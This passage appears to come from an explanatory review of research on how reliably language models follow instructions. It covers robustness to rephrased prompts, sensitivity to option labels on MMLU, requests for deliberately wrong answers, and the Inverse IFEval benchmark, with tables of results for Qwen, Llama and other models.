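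The effect of size is easier to judge between models with nearly equal IFEval scores, because they can lose about the same number of points. Qwen3-4B scored 85.2% on IFEval and 74.5% across the rephrasings. Qwen3-235B scored slightly higher on IFEval, at 86.3%, but fell to 73.8% across the rephrasings, so it was no more robust to rewording despite having almost 60 times as many parameters. It did somewhat better than Qwen3-4B on the full set of variants, with a reliable@10 of 56.6%. Gemma 3 12B had a lower IFEval score than either but a higher reliable@10, at 59.5%.

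Training also matters at a fixed size. Llama 3.3 70B scored 13.9 points higher on reliable@10 than Llama 3.1 70B. Dong and colleagues say Qwen3-14B scores lower than Qwen3-32B on IFEval but higher on reliable@10. In their own results, however, the 14B model scored higher on both. Gemma 3 27B is a better example, since it ranked 17th among the open models on IFEval but seventh on reliable@10.

The type of constraint also made a large difference. When told to write entirely in capital letters, six strong models had an average accuracy of 79.7% but a reliable@10 of only 38.7%. When told to include a title, their average accuracy was 99.1% and their reliable@10 was 96.0%.

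### Prediction, training and retrying

Dong and colleagues tried three ways to make models more reliable, including predicting, before a model responded, whether it would follow the prompt. A user or program could then choose a better wording. They measured the predictions with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a prompt the model will follow above one it won't. Guessing scores 0.5. Asking Qwen3-8B how confident it was scored 0.549, and measuring how predictable the prompt's text was to the model scored 0.497. A simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states scored 0.757, which is useful but far from dependable. Results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

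They also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on variants of IFEval's prompts, paired with successful responses from Llama 3.3 70B. Reliable@10 rose from 34.8% to more than 45%, while the same amount of training on general instructions slightly lowered it. The training variants came from the same 541 prompts as the test, and the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so the gain shows that a small model can learn to handle new wordings of familiar requests, but not that it would handle unfamiliar requests better.

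As in Vasileva's tests, the most effective remedy was to generate several responses and have a program pick one that met the constraints. With three attempts per prompt, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B both beat the 71.0% that Llama 3.3 70B achieved with one attempt and no checker. The benefit levelled off at around twelve attempts.

More reasoning also usually helped, especially in GPT-5-mini, but it made Qwen3-32B less reliable. A system prompt that described the model as highly skilled at following instructions did not help. Some system prompts that described a particular user, such as a finance manager, lowered reliable@10 by up to 8.2%.

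### Letters, numbers and Roman numerals

An even simpler test changes only how the options in a multiple-choice question are labelled. Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, gave 20 instruction-tuned models the same questions with options labelled A to D, 1 to 4 or I to IV, and told them to reply with the label alone. A response counted as correct only if it exactly matched the right label. These are the MMLU results for two model families, in percent.

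| Model | Letters | Numbers | Roman numerals | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 5.5 | 37.7 | 0.4 | 37.4 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 17.9 | 56.7 | 0.8 | 55.9 |
| Qwen 3B | 13.1 | 62.7 | 21.3 | 49.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.4 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 14B | 76.2 | 75.9 | 68.4 | 7.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 79.9 | 79.6 | 78.7 | 1.2 |
| Qwen 72B | 80.0 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 7.8 |
| Llama 1B | 44.7 | 44.7 | 39.5 | 5.2 |
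| Llama 3B | 55.9 | 57.7 | 53.7 | 4.0 |
| Llama 8B | 29.1 | 65.4 | 2.9 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.5 | 80.6 | 8.4 | 72.2 |

Averaged over all 20 models, accuracy was 30.4 points lower with Roman numerals than with numbers. In Qwen, sensitivity to labels almost disappeared between 3B and 7B, but in Llama, the 1B and 3B models were much less sensitive than the 8B and 70B. The three smallest Qwen models had gaps of 37 to 56 points, far larger than the 7.8-point gap in Qwen 72B that Lim and Lim cite when they suggest that scale may make the problem worse.

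Most of these failures concern the form of the answer. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, Qwen 3B gave one of the permitted letters only 7% of the time, compared with 85% for Qwen 7B. Many models replied with a number when told to use a letter or Roman numeral. A model that writes "2" instead of "II" may have chosen the right option but still disobeyed the instruction, so the scores measure obedience more than knowledge. Lim and Lim compressed the models to four bits per weight and tested the 70B models on only 5% of the questions, which adds some uncertainty.

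Three solved examples affected the two model families very differently. On MMLU-Pro, they cut the gap between label styles from 45.0 points to 6.5 for Llama 3.1 70B, but widened it from 27.6 to 36.4 for Qwen 3B. The larger model could evidently use the labels once it was shown how. Across all the models, examples did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

### Asking for the wrong answer

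*Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (Farajidizaji and Raina, 2026) changed the task itself rather than just a label, telling models to do the opposite of what they would normally do. It tested five Qwen3.5 models, from 0.8B to 27B, with thinking off. The models had to choose an incorrect option in a multiple-choice question, report the opposite of a text's sentiment, or return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

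The main measure is the instruction-following failure rate. It considers only questions that the model gets right under normal instructions, and gives the share for which it still returns the normal answer when told not to:

failure rate = P(normal answer under the unusual instruction | correct under the normal instruction)

If a model normally gets 80 questions right and still answers 60 of them correctly when told to give a wrong answer, its failure rate is 75%. The rate excludes questions the model couldn't answer in the first place, so wrong answers to those don't count as obedience.

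The table shows one dataset for each task: school science questions (ARC-Challenge), film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) and arithmetic word problems (MAWPS). The accuracy figures are for normal instructions. Each failure rate is the mean over three wordings of the instruction, shown with its standard deviation.

| Model | Science: accuracy | Science: failure rate | Reviews: accuracy | Reviews: failure rate | Arithmetic: accuracy | Arithmetic: failure rate |
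|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 65.0 | 79.8 ± 13.9 | 82.5 | 93.6 ± 4.7 | 27.0 | 60.8 ± 19.6 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 80.3 | 92.1 ± 4.1 | 84.6 | 84.1 ± 7.4 | 39.8 | 24.2 ± 11.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7 | 36.1 ± 28.2 | 89.1 | 36.8 ± 29.8 | 71.3 | 25.2 ± 5.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 94.5 | 20.1 ± 15.2 | 90.4 | 49.9 ± 36.9 | 80.7 | 4.2 ± 0.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 0.5 ± 0.4 | 92.0 | 8.6 ± 5.3 | 93.6 | 5.6 ± 3.3 |

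The 2B model answered 80% of the science questions correctly, but when told to choose a wrong option, it still chose the right one for 92% of the questions it knew. The 27B model almost never made this mistake. Formatting can't explain the difference between the models on the science and review tasks, because the researchers used probability ranking for both tasks.

The arithmetic results are less clear. A wrong number counts as avoiding the normal answer even if it isn't double the right one, so the 2B model's 24% failure rate may reflect bad arithmetic as well as obedience. Larger models didn't always do better. On another arithmetic dataset, MultiArith, the failure rate rose from 5.2% for the 9B model to 17.7% for the 27B model.

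Models in the middle of the size range were often the most sensitive to wording. On a set of reading-comprehension questions, the 2B model had a failure rate of 98.0% and a deviation of only 0.6 points, because it ignored the instruction in every wording. The 27B model was usually consistent because it obeyed. The 9B model's failure rate on financial news was 57.3%, with a deviation of 47.5 points. With three wordings, those figures are possible only if the model nearly always obeyed one and disobeyed each of the others about two-thirds of the time or more.

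### Instructions that contradict trained habits

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a wider range of requests. Its prompts contradict habits that models learn from the responses used in instruction tuning. Some ask for code without comments, deliberately incorrect answers, or advice with no lists or paragraph breaks. The test has 1,012 prompts of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Language models grade the responses, and their grades matched human-verified scores 98% of the time.

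The Qwen3 results allow a comparison by size and by reasoning. Both models are mixtures of experts, with 3B and 22B active parameters.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct (no thinking) | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (no thinking) | 40.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 49.2 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 54.2 | 70.6 |

The larger model scored 5 to 12 points higher in each comparison. Thinking raised scores more, by 14 to 30 points, so the 30B model with thinking beat the 235B model without it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning lets a model interpret an unusual instruction and correct a draft written out of habit. Thinking also raised the score of Qwen3-8B, the smallest model in the comparison.

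The contrast was largest for deliberately incorrect answers. On the Chinese prompts, Qwen3-30B scored 6.5% without thinking and 93.2% with it. But GPT-OSS-120B, which also reasons before it responds, scored only 13.6% on the same prompts. Farajidizaji and Raina tested their models only with thinking off, so the small models' failure rates might be much lower with it on.

Some models that did well on IFEval did less well on Inverse IFEval. Qwen3-235B Instruct ranked fifth on IFEval but thirteenth on Inverse IFEval, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the top two on both.
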